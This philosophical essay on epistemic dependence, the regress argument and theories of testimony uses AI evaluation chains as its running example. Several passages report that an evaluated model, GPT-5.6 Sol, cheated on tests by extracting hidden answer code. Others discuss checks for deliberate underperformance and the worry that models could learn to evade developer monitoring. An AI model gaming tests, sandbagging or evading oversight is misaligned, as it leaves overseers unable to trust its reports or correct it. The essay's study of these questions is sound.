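# Epistemic dependence and whether some unverified trust is unavoidable

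## What it means to depend on others for knowledge, and why checking seems to need an end

Epistemic dependence means relying on others for a belief whose evidence one does not have and often could not assess. It covers most of what anyone believes about history, medicine or physics. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed some beliefs of his own that he held without evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. People deal with this dependence partly by checking one another, but the checkers depend on instruments, records and colleagues that ought to be checked too. It is not obvious that such checking can ever be complete. If it can't, everyone who relies on a check also trusts something that nobody has checked, and it matters whether that trust can be reasonable.

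Suppose an official has to decide whether a government department may use a certain AI system. An evaluator assures the official in a written report that the system does not deceive its operators. The evaluator checked this by running tests. Its engineers checked the tests using the developer's logs of the system's past behaviour and software that scores the system's answers. Staff at the two organisations checked the software and the logs on computers, which the manufacturer's staff had tested on other computers. If the official keeps asking who checked each part, the answer will sooner or later be that nobody checked this one, but nobody has had trouble with it.

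The evaluator's report is testimony, meaning any statement that someone offers as true, from a casual remark to a scientific paper. The series from the report down to the computers and staff is a verification chain, in which people check each link with the help of the next one down. Terminal trust is trust in the last link, the person, institution, instrument or system that nothing further checks. Real chains branch. Here the software and the logs have separate histories, so the official probably depends on several last links and could not name most of them.

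Such a chain also includes evidence that is not testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) takes an example from Kant. A man who packs a suitcase in front of a friend, with no plan to travel, gives the friend misleading evidence. If he says "I am leaving town", he also invites the friend to believe him and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. A log file is evidence in the way the packed suitcase is. The developer's statement that the logs are complete and unedited is testimony, and without it the logs are of little use to the evaluator.

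### A real chain

Published evaluations of AI systems have much the same structure. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, a view of its step-by-step reasoning before answering, a setup guide for outside assessors, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

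The measurement went badly because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, if it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which were shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

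METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions at their request. It also warned that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. This is unusually candid, but readers still have to take METR's word on whether the approval process changed anything of substance, and METR has to take OpenAI's word on many other matters.

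METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5. OpenAI's answers raised METR's confidence that its results were not misleading, and an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's assessment therefore relied on both the developer's testimony and an AI system. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, another AI company, it drew on material that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including in-house test suites and an internal survey about use of the model.

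None of these documents would satisfy the official. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused much more on what the model could do than on whether it was honest. The imaginary report makes a harder claim than the real ones, and its chain would presumably be longer.

### Trust, reliance and assurance

People use "trust" for several attitudes, and in cases like this a person can have one without the others. Trust in the full sense leaves the truster open to betrayal as well as disappointment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier traced the difference to the other person's goodwill, and Katherine Hawley to a commitment that person has made.

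Reliance is acting on the assumption that someone can do a thing and is trying to, without assuming that they succeed. An official who accepts the evaluator's report but keeps a member of staff watching the system is relying on the evaluator in this sense. (Many philosophers use the word more widely, so that people also rely on chairs and on the weather.)

Assurance is confidence that comes from a mechanism that prevents the other party from acting otherwise. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), which separated trust from assurance, defined assurance more loosely, as what a person has when they see that the other party's incentives lead them to cooperate. Cheshire (2011), in *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?*, treats assurance structures on the internet as replacements for trust between people, but they replace only some of that trust. If an AI system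 with access to tax records runs on a machine with no outside connection, an official need not trust the system to keep the records private, but does need to trust whoever inspected the machine.

Terminal trust is broader than trust in Baier's or Hawley's sense, because the last link may be a computer, which has neither goodwill nor commitments. Paul Faulkner's term "predictive trust" fits those cases better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as depending on something and believing that it will perform.

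### The regress argument

The official's questions follow the pattern of a very old argument. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, introduce it with a chain of testimony. A neighbour reports that a poisonous snake has escaped from the zoo. The neighbour heard it from the police, the head of police heard it from the zoo's director, and the director heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Someone who insisted on a good reason for believing each of these people would be on the telephone all night. Atkinson and Peijnenburg admit that this would be odd behaviour, but their point is that, in principle, if a reason counts only when another good reason backs it, there seems to be no place to stop.

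The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* turns this into a formal argument. It needs one technical term. A basic belief is a belief whose justification does not come from other beliefs. In slightly simplified form the argument runs:

1. Every justified belief is either basic or gets its justification from a chain of other beliefs.
2. There are no basic justified beliefs.
3. So every justified belief gets its justification from a chain of other beliefs.
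4. Every such chain is endless, or circular, or contains a belief that has no justification.
5. An endless chain justifies nothing.
6. A circular chain justifies nothing.
7. A chain that contains an unjustified belief justifies nothing.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 4 lists the only forms a chain of justification can take if, as premise 2 says, there are no basic beliefs. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks some beliefs are justified has to reject premise 2, 5, 6 or 7.

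The ancient version is called Agrippa's trilemma, after a Greek philosopher who probably lived in the first century AD and about whom historians know very little. Sextus Empiricus, a physician and sceptic of the following century, recorded the method. Someone who is asked for a reason, then for a reason for that, and so on, must either go on for ever, assume something without proof, or rely on the claim they were supposed to establish. Sextus thought the right response was to suspend judgement, and that calm would follow. A sceptic of his school gives up the claim to know but can still go along with custom and appearances, which, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out, includes taking the neighbour's word about the snake and acting on it.

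Most philosophers have wanted more than that, and the usual ways out each reject one premise.

Foundationalists reject premise 2. They hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, and that all others rest on these. Aristotle held this view, and many modern foundationalists say that sensory experience supports the basic beliefs. The usual objection is that a reason for stopping at a particular belief would extend the chain, while stopping without a reason would be arbitrary.

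Coherentists let beliefs support one another, and are often described as rejecting premise 6. In its developed form, their position is that a whole system of beliefs is justified by how well its parts fit together, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system. This has little to do with arguing in a circle. Critics object that statements can fit together perfectly and still be false, as they do in a good realistic novel.

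Infinitists reject premise 5 and accept an endless series of reasons. Hardly anyone took this seriously until Peter Klein defended it around 2000. Klein requires only that a person have each further reason available when asked for it, not that they have already gone through the series. Similarly, most people can work out 366 + 71 without having stored the answer. The standard objection is that people have finite minds and lives, so they cannot hold infinitely many beliefs.

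Premise 7 has also had opponents, who hold that a chain of justification can end in something unjustified and still justify the beliefs that depend on it.

All this concerns reasons, but a verification chain consists of checks. A reason can be available to someone who has never thought of it, whereas a person or machine has to carry out a check at a particular time, usually using some resources, so any completed series of checks is finite. Klein's solution doesn't help the official, except as a policy of being willing to check one more thing whenever somebody raises a doubt. The chain must either have a last link or loop back on itself, as it would if the evaluator's engineers had used the AI system under test to write the software that scores it. Every link in such a loop has been checked, but the chain uses a source to support trust in that same source, which philosophers call epistemic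 circularity.

### Unchecked, uncheckable, unreasonable

It seems, then, that every chain has an unchecked link unless it is circular. This does not show that some link could never be checked, or that trust in the last link is unreasonable, though people often draw these conclusions. Each claim needs a separate argument.

Any particular link in a chain of trust can be checked, even though the checking can never be finished. The official can pay somebody to inspect the computers, but that inspector becomes a new last link, whom the official can pay somebody else to inspect. Hardwig similarly says that he can readily imagine getting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. Even if every chain ends somewhere, it doesn't follow that they all end in the same place. In the textbook example that Atkinson and Peijnenburg repeat, every mammal has a mother, but no one animal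 is the mother of all mammals.

A claim that something is uncheckable should also specify who cannot check it. METR worried that further training might teach future models to evade their developer's monitoring instead of behaving better. It said that an outside evaluator cannot rule this out in an ordinary evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. That limit depends on the evaluation arrangement and would change under a different one. Some things may be uncheckable by anyone. Memory is a plausible example, since it is hard to describe a test of memory that does not rely on memory. But the claim that nobody can check something is much stronger than the claim about METR, and it does not follow merely from the fact that chains of checking are finite.

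Another problem with the claim that terminal trust is unreasonable is that a person can have good reason to trust something no one has checked. The official may know that the engineers have a long record of sound work, that they would lose their jobs over a faked log, and that rivals have looked for faults and found none. None of this is a check on the logs in question, but it does seem to be some reason to believe them. Trust is blind when it is held without any reason to think its object reliable and does not respond to signs that the object is unreliable. People can trust an unchecked link blindly, but they need not.

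METR's report contains an example of a reason for trust that falls short of a check. OpenAI's monitoring had found cases in which the model misbehaved, and OpenAI shared them with METR. METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would also catch something worse. The inference has some force, but catching clumsy misbehaviour does not show that OpenAI would catch skilled misbehaviour, and METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour. The official has to decide how much weight to give a reason like this, and opinions differ. One view is that trust comes before evidence, and people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless something counts against it. Another is that evidence should decide whom we rely on, including at the last link. A third is that checking can shrink what must be trusted, perhaps until the remaining trust carries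 little risk.

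## The view that trust comes before evidence

Philosophers have defended several versions of the claim that trust comes before evidence. Hardwig makes the mildest claim, that most of what people reasonably believe depends on evidence that somebody else has. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and Tyler Burge and Richard Foley more recently, held that people have a right to believe what others tell them before they know anything about the speaker. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that nobody could weigh evidence without first having trusted someone. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and they have quite different implications for the official who has to decide about an AI system.

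### Believing on somebody else's evidence

Hardwig imagines two people, A and B. A has evidence for some proposition, p. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig thinks this gives B a good reason to believe p too, though an odd one, because it is not evidence that p is true. By evidence he means anything that counts towards establishing p, whether facts or sound arguments. B has evidence only that A has carried out the inquiry needed to find out about p.

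Hardwig has several arguments for drawing the line there. One is that the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A. If studies show that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer, they don't become better evidence when B hears of them. He also argues that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish that something is true by finding out who believes it. In a footnote he adds a third person, C, an expert who has evidence against p. When A and C disagree, only A's evidence counts against C's, not B's good opinion of A.

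In the cases that interest Hardwig most, B has not made the inquiry, could not make it and perhaps could never learn to, cannot judge whether A's evidence is any good, and may not even understand it. Hardwig's own example is his belief that relativity is correct. He struggled with first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support that belief. He still thinks a belief like this is rational, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture came to know more. This argument will not persuade a determined sceptic, but anyone else would find those consequences hard to accept.

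B could try to reduce the dependence by checking up on A. A patient whose doctor recommends a cardiologist can ask other doctors about the local cardiologists. The formula then gets longer, because B now has good reasons to think that C is well placed to vouch for A's reasons. The patient may well end up with a better cardiologist, but now depends on the other doctors too. In Hardwig's view, B has only extended and refined the dependence. He grants that a talented person could escape reliance on any given expert by studying the subject, but someone who tried to do this for every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs about most of them.

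Hardwig concludes that lay people should usually not make up their own minds about a question on which there are experts, a view many philosophers dislike. Lay people can raise objections, but they have to let the experts judge them. He makes an exception for signs that an expert is biased, lying, or covering up for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to lay people than to other experts, who can test the arguments and will probably catch a colleague who argues in bad faith. If the best experts disagree, he thinks lay people should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some basis that is not rational.

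Hardwig's chain of authorities must end with someone who has the evidence, but that person can still trust other people and things. METR's staff had evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol in Hardwig's sense, because they ran the tests, but they still trusted their computers and OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire. His chain therefore stops well before the official's chain of checks does. B also can't usually tell whether the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. Three colleagues may each tell the official that somebody tested a system thoroughly, when nobody has tested it and each heard the claim from one of the others. The official would then have quite good reasons to believe in evidence that does not exist. Hardwig accepts that such things happen, and says that B can have good reasons to believe p even when A has none.

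### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig's main example is meant to show that experts, like lay people, can lack the evidence themselves. It is a 1983 article with 99 authors on charmed particles, a kind of very short-lived subatomic particle. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how the team worked. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. They divided into five groups, looked through more than two million pictures, made measurements on 300,000 interesting events, and ended up with 47 events involving charmed particles. The group that analysed about a third of the data spent about 60 person-years on that alone.

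No one person could have done this experiment, and there would have been no point in trying, because Bugg expected someone to find a considerably better technique within three years. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and maintained the equipment. A few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue over it. Hardwig warns against assuming that those few understood the whole procedure.

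The example is extreme, though not for particle physics. In *Trust in Science*, Rolin gives two ordinary reasons why scientists work like this: collecting and analysing the evidence can take too long or cost too much for one person, and a project may need several kinds of expertise. Hardwig lays out the structure of the resulting knowledge schematically. A knows m, and B knows n. C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o. D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p. E knows only that D knows p, which leaves the question of whether anyone knows p.

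Hardwig offers two answers. The first is that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is that the group knows p, although no member does. He suspects that philosophers will find the second easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. A third possibility is that nobody knows p, but he does not find this attractive, because much of modern science would then not be knowledge. The example also challenges his own claim that a sound chain ends with someone who has the necessary evidence, since this chain branches and ends with several people, each of whom has only part of the evidence.

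### Whether B has evidence after all

Ben Almassi, among others, has objected that B does have evidence for p. Suppose B thinks p is as likely to be true as false, and knows that A answers such questions correctly nine times out of ten. When A says that p is true, B should become 90% confident of it. If evidence is whatever makes a proposition more probable, then A's statement is evidence for p.

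Hardwig's arguments look weaker in this light. A's word does not strengthen the total case for p because it adds nothing for someone who already has A's data. Similarly, smoke adds no evidence of fire for someone standing in front of the fire, but it is still evidence for someone a mile away. When another expert, C, disagrees with A, a person who knows only their opinions should let the two offset each other, at least if A and C are about equally reliable.

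So the objection seems right about the word "evidence", but it weakens Hardwig's argument less than one might expect. He says that most of his paper stands as long as B's reasons depend on A's, and they plainly do. If A made the result up, B's careful inquiries into A's reputation have given B a reason to believe something nobody has shown.

Boaz Miller has defended a stronger version of Hardwig's claim. As Miller and Freiman describe his argument in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, it starts from the fact that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence. Suppose a scientist accepts a colleague's announcement in two cases. The colleague's evidence is sound in the first and defective in the second, but the scientist knows the same things about the colleague in both. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first case. Since nothing in the scientist's own mind differs,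 Miller concludes that the colleague must hold the evidence that justifies the scientist's belief.

This shows that what B knows can depend on facts about A that B can't detect, but not that B's own reasons were too weak to make the belief reasonable. A person who reads the time from a working clock may know the time, while a person who reads the right time from a stopped clock does not, but both are equally reasonable if the clocks look the same. A critic of Hardwig can likewise say that the two scientists were equally reasonable and one was unlucky. The critics whom Miller and Freiman discuss say that hearers usually have plenty of indirect evidence, such as confirmation from other people, signs that a speaker is sincere, and experts' records of successful prediction. One of these critics, Alvin Goldman, infers that trust in experts need not be blind.

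### Trust without enough evidence about the other person

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig went further and called the trust that scientists place in one another at least partly blind. His argument begins by defending the principle that if A knows that B knows p, then A knows p. (The earlier article used the letters the other way round.) Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, observes that this principle doesn't seem to involve any trust. It is hardly controversial, since if B knows p, then p is true, and anyone who knows that B knows p can work out that p is true. A is only drawing a conclusion from a well-founded belief about B.

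Kappel suggests that Hardwig was really interested in a different situation, in which members of a team lack enough evidence that their colleagues have done their parts properly. Hardwig argued that science is often like this. To be trustworthy in his sense, a researcher must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and people in other specialities can rarely check this for themselves. He thought they could not rely on researchers' self-interest instead, because scientists detect cheating too rarely and deal with one another too seldom for honesty always to be in their interest. They could not rely on punishment either, because institutions' sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective, as Miller and Freiman report him saying. He concluded that a scientific community "has no alternative to trust", which includes trust in its members' characters.

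"Blind" is a slightly misleading word for this trust. Hardwig meant that A can't see B's reasons and takes B's honesty and competence partly for granted. He did not recommend fully blind trust, which would also ignore warning signs, and field studies suggest that scientists don't practise it. Miller and Freiman describe Susann Wagenknecht's research on an interdisciplinary team whose members questioned their collaborators about their work and noticed how well they answered. The team members also looked at where people worked and published, although such indicators may have little to do with reliability. Edouard Machery goes further and argues that scientists need only rely on one another, without trust.

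If Hardwig is right that evidence about colleagues sometimes runs out, we need to explain how trust can take its place. Kappel proposes that trust is a disposition to accept what someone says in a certain field, and that this disposition does not come from a belief that the person is trustworthy. When a person A trusts a speaker B in this way, A can gain knowledge under three conditions. First, B must in fact be trustworthy. Second, A's trust must be discriminating, meaning that it tends to pick out trustworthy sources. If A would have believed anybody, A was merely lucky that B was honest. Third, A must be sensitive to defeaters, which are reasons that remove or weaken a belief's justification.

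A person who trusts others need not personally distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Kappel suspects that social arrangements often do this for people, without their knowing how. A patient who believes whichever doctor is on duty is poor at making this distinction, but the hospital may make up for it by hiring carefully.

Kappel admits a difficulty. Suppose someone is more confident of p than their own evidence warrants, simply because they trust the friend who told them. Either they have further evidence about the friend, which justifies the extra confidence, or they seem to be irrational. Kappel responds with process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. People who accept that theory about eyesight and memory have some reason to accept it about trust.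 But it is a theory about which beliefs are justified, and it gives little guidance to someone choosing whom to believe. The official who wants to know whether the evaluator is trustworthy can learn from it only that trusting the evaluator will work out well if the evaluator is trustworthy.

### A right to believe what one is told

Reid thought people do not need evidence about a speaker before believing what the speaker says. In a 1764 book he described two dispositions that fit together, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others say. He argued that the disposition to believe could not come from experience. If it did, it would be weakest in small children, who have the least experience, and would grow as they learned how reliable people are. But children believe nearly everything, and experience makes them more cautious. David Hume had taken the opposite view, that testimony deserves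 belief only because experience shows that what people say usually matches the facts.

Reid's observation about children is a good one, but it describes what people do, and they might be wrong to do it. Reid believed that God gave people both dispositions so that they could learn from one another. Someone who doesn't share that belief needs a different reason to think the arrangement is sound.

Burge offered one in 1993. His Acceptance Principle gives a person a right to accept something as true if somebody presents it as true and the person understands it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. This is a default entitlement, since the hearer needs no prior evidence about the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives the argument in three steps:

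1. Speech and writing are indications of propositional thought, meaning thought with a content that can be true or false.
2. Propositional thought is an indication of a rational source.
3. People can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

The hearer does not have to go through these steps or even be able to follow them. Burge distinguishes justification, which comes from having reasons, from entitlement, which a person can have without understanding it or being able to find it by reflection. Children are entitled to believe their eyes although they do not know what makes eyesight reliable. Burge thinks hearers are in a similar position.

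Burge compared testimony with memory. Someone working through a long proof uses a result from the first page when they get to the tenth. They do not add a premise stating that their memory is reliable, and if every use of memory needed such a premise, they could never finish. Memory keeps the earlier result, and whatever supported it, available for later use. Burge thought testimony can pass a belief from one person to another in much the same way.

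The third step is the hardest to accept, because an intelligent liar is also a rational source. Burge answered, roughly, that reason exists partly to present the truth, so lying needs a special explanation that telling the truth does not. That may be so, but such explanations are common, since people lie to sell things, to avoid blame and to be polite. The step seems to depend on an assumption about how often people have such motives, which Hume would say can only come from experience.

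Burge has since given up part of his position. He first held that a hearer's right to believe could be entirely a priori, meaning independent of experience, even though the hearer has to see or hear the words. He reasoned that the right can survive in some cases where the hearer misperceives them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later decided that it survives only because people presume on a massive scale that perception is reliable, so all belief from testimony rests at least minimally on experience. He kept the Acceptance Principle and still denies that the hearer needs to infer anything about the speaker.

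Foley reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in a 2001 book on trust in oneself and others. He distinguished derivative authority, which people grant someone because of information about them, such as their training or record, from fundamental authority, which people grant when they take someone's opinion as a reason to believe something without having any such information. Foley argued that consistency requires people to grant fundamental authority. Everyone has to trust their own faculties without a guarantee that these are reliable. Other people have much the same faculties, and have shaped most of one's opinions since childhood, so it would be strange to trust one's own opinions and give theirs no weight.

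Foley's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Burge's. Kappel reads both as holding that people have a general but defeasible reason to expect others to be right. For Foley, though, that reason is defeated when a person already has a trustworthy opinion that conflicts with the other person's. That general reason therefore gives a lay person no grounds to defer to an expert they disagree with. They would need information about the expert, which is the kind of evidence that the general reason was supposed to make unnecessary.

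### Whether the default covers machines

Burge's argument starts from speech and writing as signs of thought, so it is unclear whether it applies to anything a machine produces. Nobody supposes that a thermometer thinks. People rely on it because they or its makers have reasons to believe that its reading matches the temperature. Programs that prove theorems are a harder case, because a mathematician who accepts their output could claim to be relying on the designers' reasoning about how to make it correct. In 1998, Burge defended the view that a mathematician can know a theorem a priori through a computer proof. His later change of mind about perception presumably applies here too, since the mathematician has to read the result.

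A language model's answers are hard to fit into either pattern. The developers did not reason their way to the particular sentence the model produces, and usually had no opinion about it, so the model itself would have to be a rational source for the entitlement to apply. Whether fluent text shows that a system thinks is a central point of disagreement, and a defender of the entitlement can't assume that it does. Tracing the text back to the many rational people whose writing it derives from doesn't solve the problem, because Burge's comparison with memory works only if the content arrives unchanged. A model recombines what those people wrote, and can easily produce a false sentence from true ones.

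Foley's argument also gives little support for trusting a language model by default. It depends on other people having faculties like one's own, and we would need evidence that a language model is similar to a person. Reasons for distrust can also override default trust. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a fairly good reason not to trust what that model says about its own work, whether or not it has thoughts.

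People probably need evidence that a machine is reliable before they can reasonably believe what it tells them. They may have excellent evidence, but a theory designed for conversation between people doesn't supply it.

### Gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker objects that a right to believe whatever one is told, unless something counts against it, would license gullibility. In her view, a hearer has to assess the speaker for sincerity and competence. This assessment can be informal and largely unconscious. Adults routinely notice hesitation, evasiveness and implausible claims. But on her view, a hearer who did none of this would have no right to believe the speaker, even if there happened to be no reason for doubt.

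In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) also treats trust as the default. She replies that gullibility means culpably ignoring or playing down signs that someone is untrustworthy, so a default that responds to such signs is not gullible. Small children do miss these signs, but she does not count their trust as gullibility because they have no other way to learn. Kappel's condition that trust must be sensitive to defeaters serves the same purpose.

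Both sides now want the hearer to stay alert, which narrows the disagreement a good deal. They still differ over whether to trust a speaker when the hearer has noticed no sign that the speaker is reliable or unreliable. It hardly matters which side is right when a stranger gives directions to the station, because strangers rarely gain anything by lying about this and a mistake wastes only a few minutes.

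The gullibility objection seems to merit more weight against trust in specialised sources, or sources whose faults are well hidden, than against trust in ordinary conversation. Noticing nothing wrong is a reason for confidence only to the extent that the hearer would have noticed a problem. A careful fraud leaves few signs, and a lay person may be unable to read them. Hardwig says that a patient may suspect that a doctor is incompetent, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. In these cases, trusting "unless there are reasons not to" offers less protection than it appears to, and Fricker's demand for a closer look may not offer much more. The hearer needs somebody who can find the reasons if they exist.

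### What people have to trust before they can check anything

Hume and Fricker describe hearers who already know how to weigh evidence about a speaker. Wittgenstein asked, in effect, how they learned to do this. His notes from 1949 to 1951, published as *On Certainty*, refer to trust about thirty times by Coliva's count. He writes: "The child learns by believing the adult. Doubt comes after belief." A child who refused to accept that this colour is called blue until someone had shown that the teacher was reliable would never learn the words needed to ask whether the teacher was reliable.

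Wittgenstein thought that something similar holds for adults. When people inquire into a particular question, they leave other things unquestioned, such as that physical objects exist and that the earth is very old. He compared these to the hinges on which a door turns. They look like factual claims, but people do not normally test them, because tests depend on them. A geologist who dates a rock assumes that the earth has a long past. If that were in doubt, the instrument's reading would not support any particular date.

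Coliva calls this attitude "hinge trust", a stance of openness and unquestioning reliance. It comes before belief, if belief means accepting something for reasons. She insists that it is trust in its basic form, and that people can have it towards their senses, textbooks, ropes and Google Maps as well as towards one another. On her account, people trust sources first, rather than because they have found them reliable. By trusting, they acquire methods of inquiry, which they can then use to find out which sources are reliable. If people had needed a record of success before they could trust, she says, humans would have died out long before they had collected enough evidence.

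Coliva makes two claims here. The first is that children in fact learn by trusting. The second is that trust is a condition of having methods of inquiry at all, so that nobody could do without it even in principle. The first claim is hard to deny but does not settle much, because the way a person acquired a method need not be what supports it now. Someone who discovers that their arithmetic teacher was a habitual liar has no need to give up arithmetic. The second claim is more ambitious and, for the most general hinges, fairly convincing. Any evidence that there are physical objects would have to come from looking at or touching some, which already assumes that they exist. William Alston argued on similar grounds that nobody can establish that perception is reliable without relying on perception.

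Some hinges are less secure. Coliva distinguishes hinges that every empirical inquiry presupposes from hinges that only some inquiries presuppose, and people can give up the second kind. Wittgenstein treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the Moon, a belief that became false about twenty years later. Galileo inherited the belief that the earth is at the centre of the universe, began to treat it as a hypothesis, and then abandoned it. He could do so only because he had learned a great deal else from the same tradition.

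### Whether the starting points need a warrant

Crispin Wright agrees that inquiry begins from things people have not established. But according to Coliva, he holds that trust involves risk, and that taking the risk is rational only with some kind of warrant. Since evidence is not available, he looks for a warrant that does not depend on it. Like Burge, he calls this warrant an entitlement, but Burge's kind comes from natural abilities that work reliably.

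Wright described one kind of entitlement in a 2004 paper. Every investigation has presuppositions, which a person could not doubt without also doubting the point of the investigation. For example, someone who reads a dial presupposes that their eyes are working. Wright thinks a person may take a presupposition for granted if there is no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end. A person who felt obliged to justify the presupposition first would face an infinite series of investigations and could never begin the one they cared about.

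Wright responds directly to the regress argument by accepting that the demand for further reasons would never end, and he treats this as grounds for dropping the demand at certain points. A sceptic can reply that a presupposition is no more likely to be true because people can't do without it. Wright's entitlement makes it reasonable to proceed on the presupposition but doesn't provide a reason to think it true.

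Coliva rejects the search for a warrant. She thinks the basic hinges help to define rational inquiry, so asking whether it is rational to accept them makes little sense. She also says that hinge trust involves no risk, only dependence on other people and the environment. That is hard to reconcile with her remark that trust always leaves people open to being let down. Perhaps nobody runs a risk in assuming that there are physical objects, but people do when they trust a babysitter or a laboratory, and she maintains that the attitude is the same in both cases. If so, Wright's question about what makes the risk worth running deserves an answer, at least where a person has a choice.

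### From trusting something to trusting this

The most damaging objection to the argument from hinges is that although people have to begin by trusting something, it doesn't follow that any particular source deserves their trust. A child needs to learn from some adults, whether they are good astronomers or believe that the earth is flat. This need explains why the child is not to blame for believing them, but it is no reason to think that what they say is true.

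Wright's conditions limit how far the argument reaches. The official cannot investigate anything without relying on their own memory and eyesight, and any test of these would use other faculties that are no more secure. Wright's entitlement therefore covers them. It does not cover an evaluator's logs, because someone could compare the logs with copies held elsewhere, using tools that have a much better record than the logs do. This is true even if nobody ever makes the comparison, so the logs do not become a hinge just because the chain of checks ends with them.

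Coliva herself limits the default of trust where a mistake would be very harmful. Parents hiring a babysitter for a one-year-old may have no reason to distrust the applicant, but she thinks that, as a matter of prudence, they should begin by neither trusting nor distrusting, and look at credentials and references first. She also allows that people should hold back when experts disagree. An official deciding whether a government department may use an AI system that could deceive its operators is surely closer to the parents than to a traveller asking for directions.

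Coliva would add that the parents can check references only because they learned, by trusting people, what a reference is and how to read one. The same is true of the official, but it gives the official no reason to believe this evaluator.

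## The view that evidence should decide whom we rely on

People first learn what evidence is by trusting others, but they can then ask for evidence about the people they trust, and many philosophers think they should. On this view, the official should believe the evaluator's report only on the basis of evidence that this evaluator or others of the same kind are usually right. But the official may not have enough of this evidence and may not know enough about AI to use it.

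### Hume and the evidence of experience

Hume made his case in a 1748 essay about whether to believe reports of miracles. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he denies that people can see a connection between testimony and reality before any experience. They believe witnesses because they are "accustomed to find a conformity between them". On this account, a report is evidence in much the same way as dark clouds are evidence of rain.

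Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the right to believe testimony to the right to believe what one perceives, remembers and infers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that C. A. J. Coady used the word in 1973 and called views like Reid's "anti-reductionism". Reductionists all hold, as Fricker does, that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable.

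Reductionists disagree about what these reasons must cover. In the global version, a hearer needs grounds for thinking that testimony in general is reliable, and those grounds cannot come from testimony. In the local version, the hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is reliable about this subject. An official who has worked with an evaluator for years might meet the local requirement without having thought about testimony in general.

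Coady objected that nobody has enough first-hand evidence for the global version. People mostly don't learn by observation how babies are born, how blood circulates or what the world's geography is. They have checked only a tiny share of what they have heard against the facts, and if they also count other people's checks, they are using testimony to support testimony.

Coady also argued that Hume's position has an absurd consequence. If experience alone connects testimony with the truth, people might have discovered that the two never match. He imagines Martians whose apparent reports are always false, and asks what reason anyone would have to think that the Martians were reporting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a practice of reporting may survive only where reports are mostly accurate, just as people keep building private swimming pools only where there is considerable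 wealth, and nobody concludes that the link between pools and wealth can be known without experience. This seems a good answer, but it doesn't address the shortage of first-hand evidence.

Tomoji Shogenji tries to deal with the shortage by treating the reliability of testimony as a hypothesis. The hypothesis gains a little support whenever someone acts on what they have heard and things turn out as expected, which happens many times a day. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that the evidence begins to accumulate in early childhood. Small children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. They can see the object and can see that the speaker sees it too, so they might reasonably conclude that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on this, and he admits that babies may have to assume it before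 they can work out what words mean.

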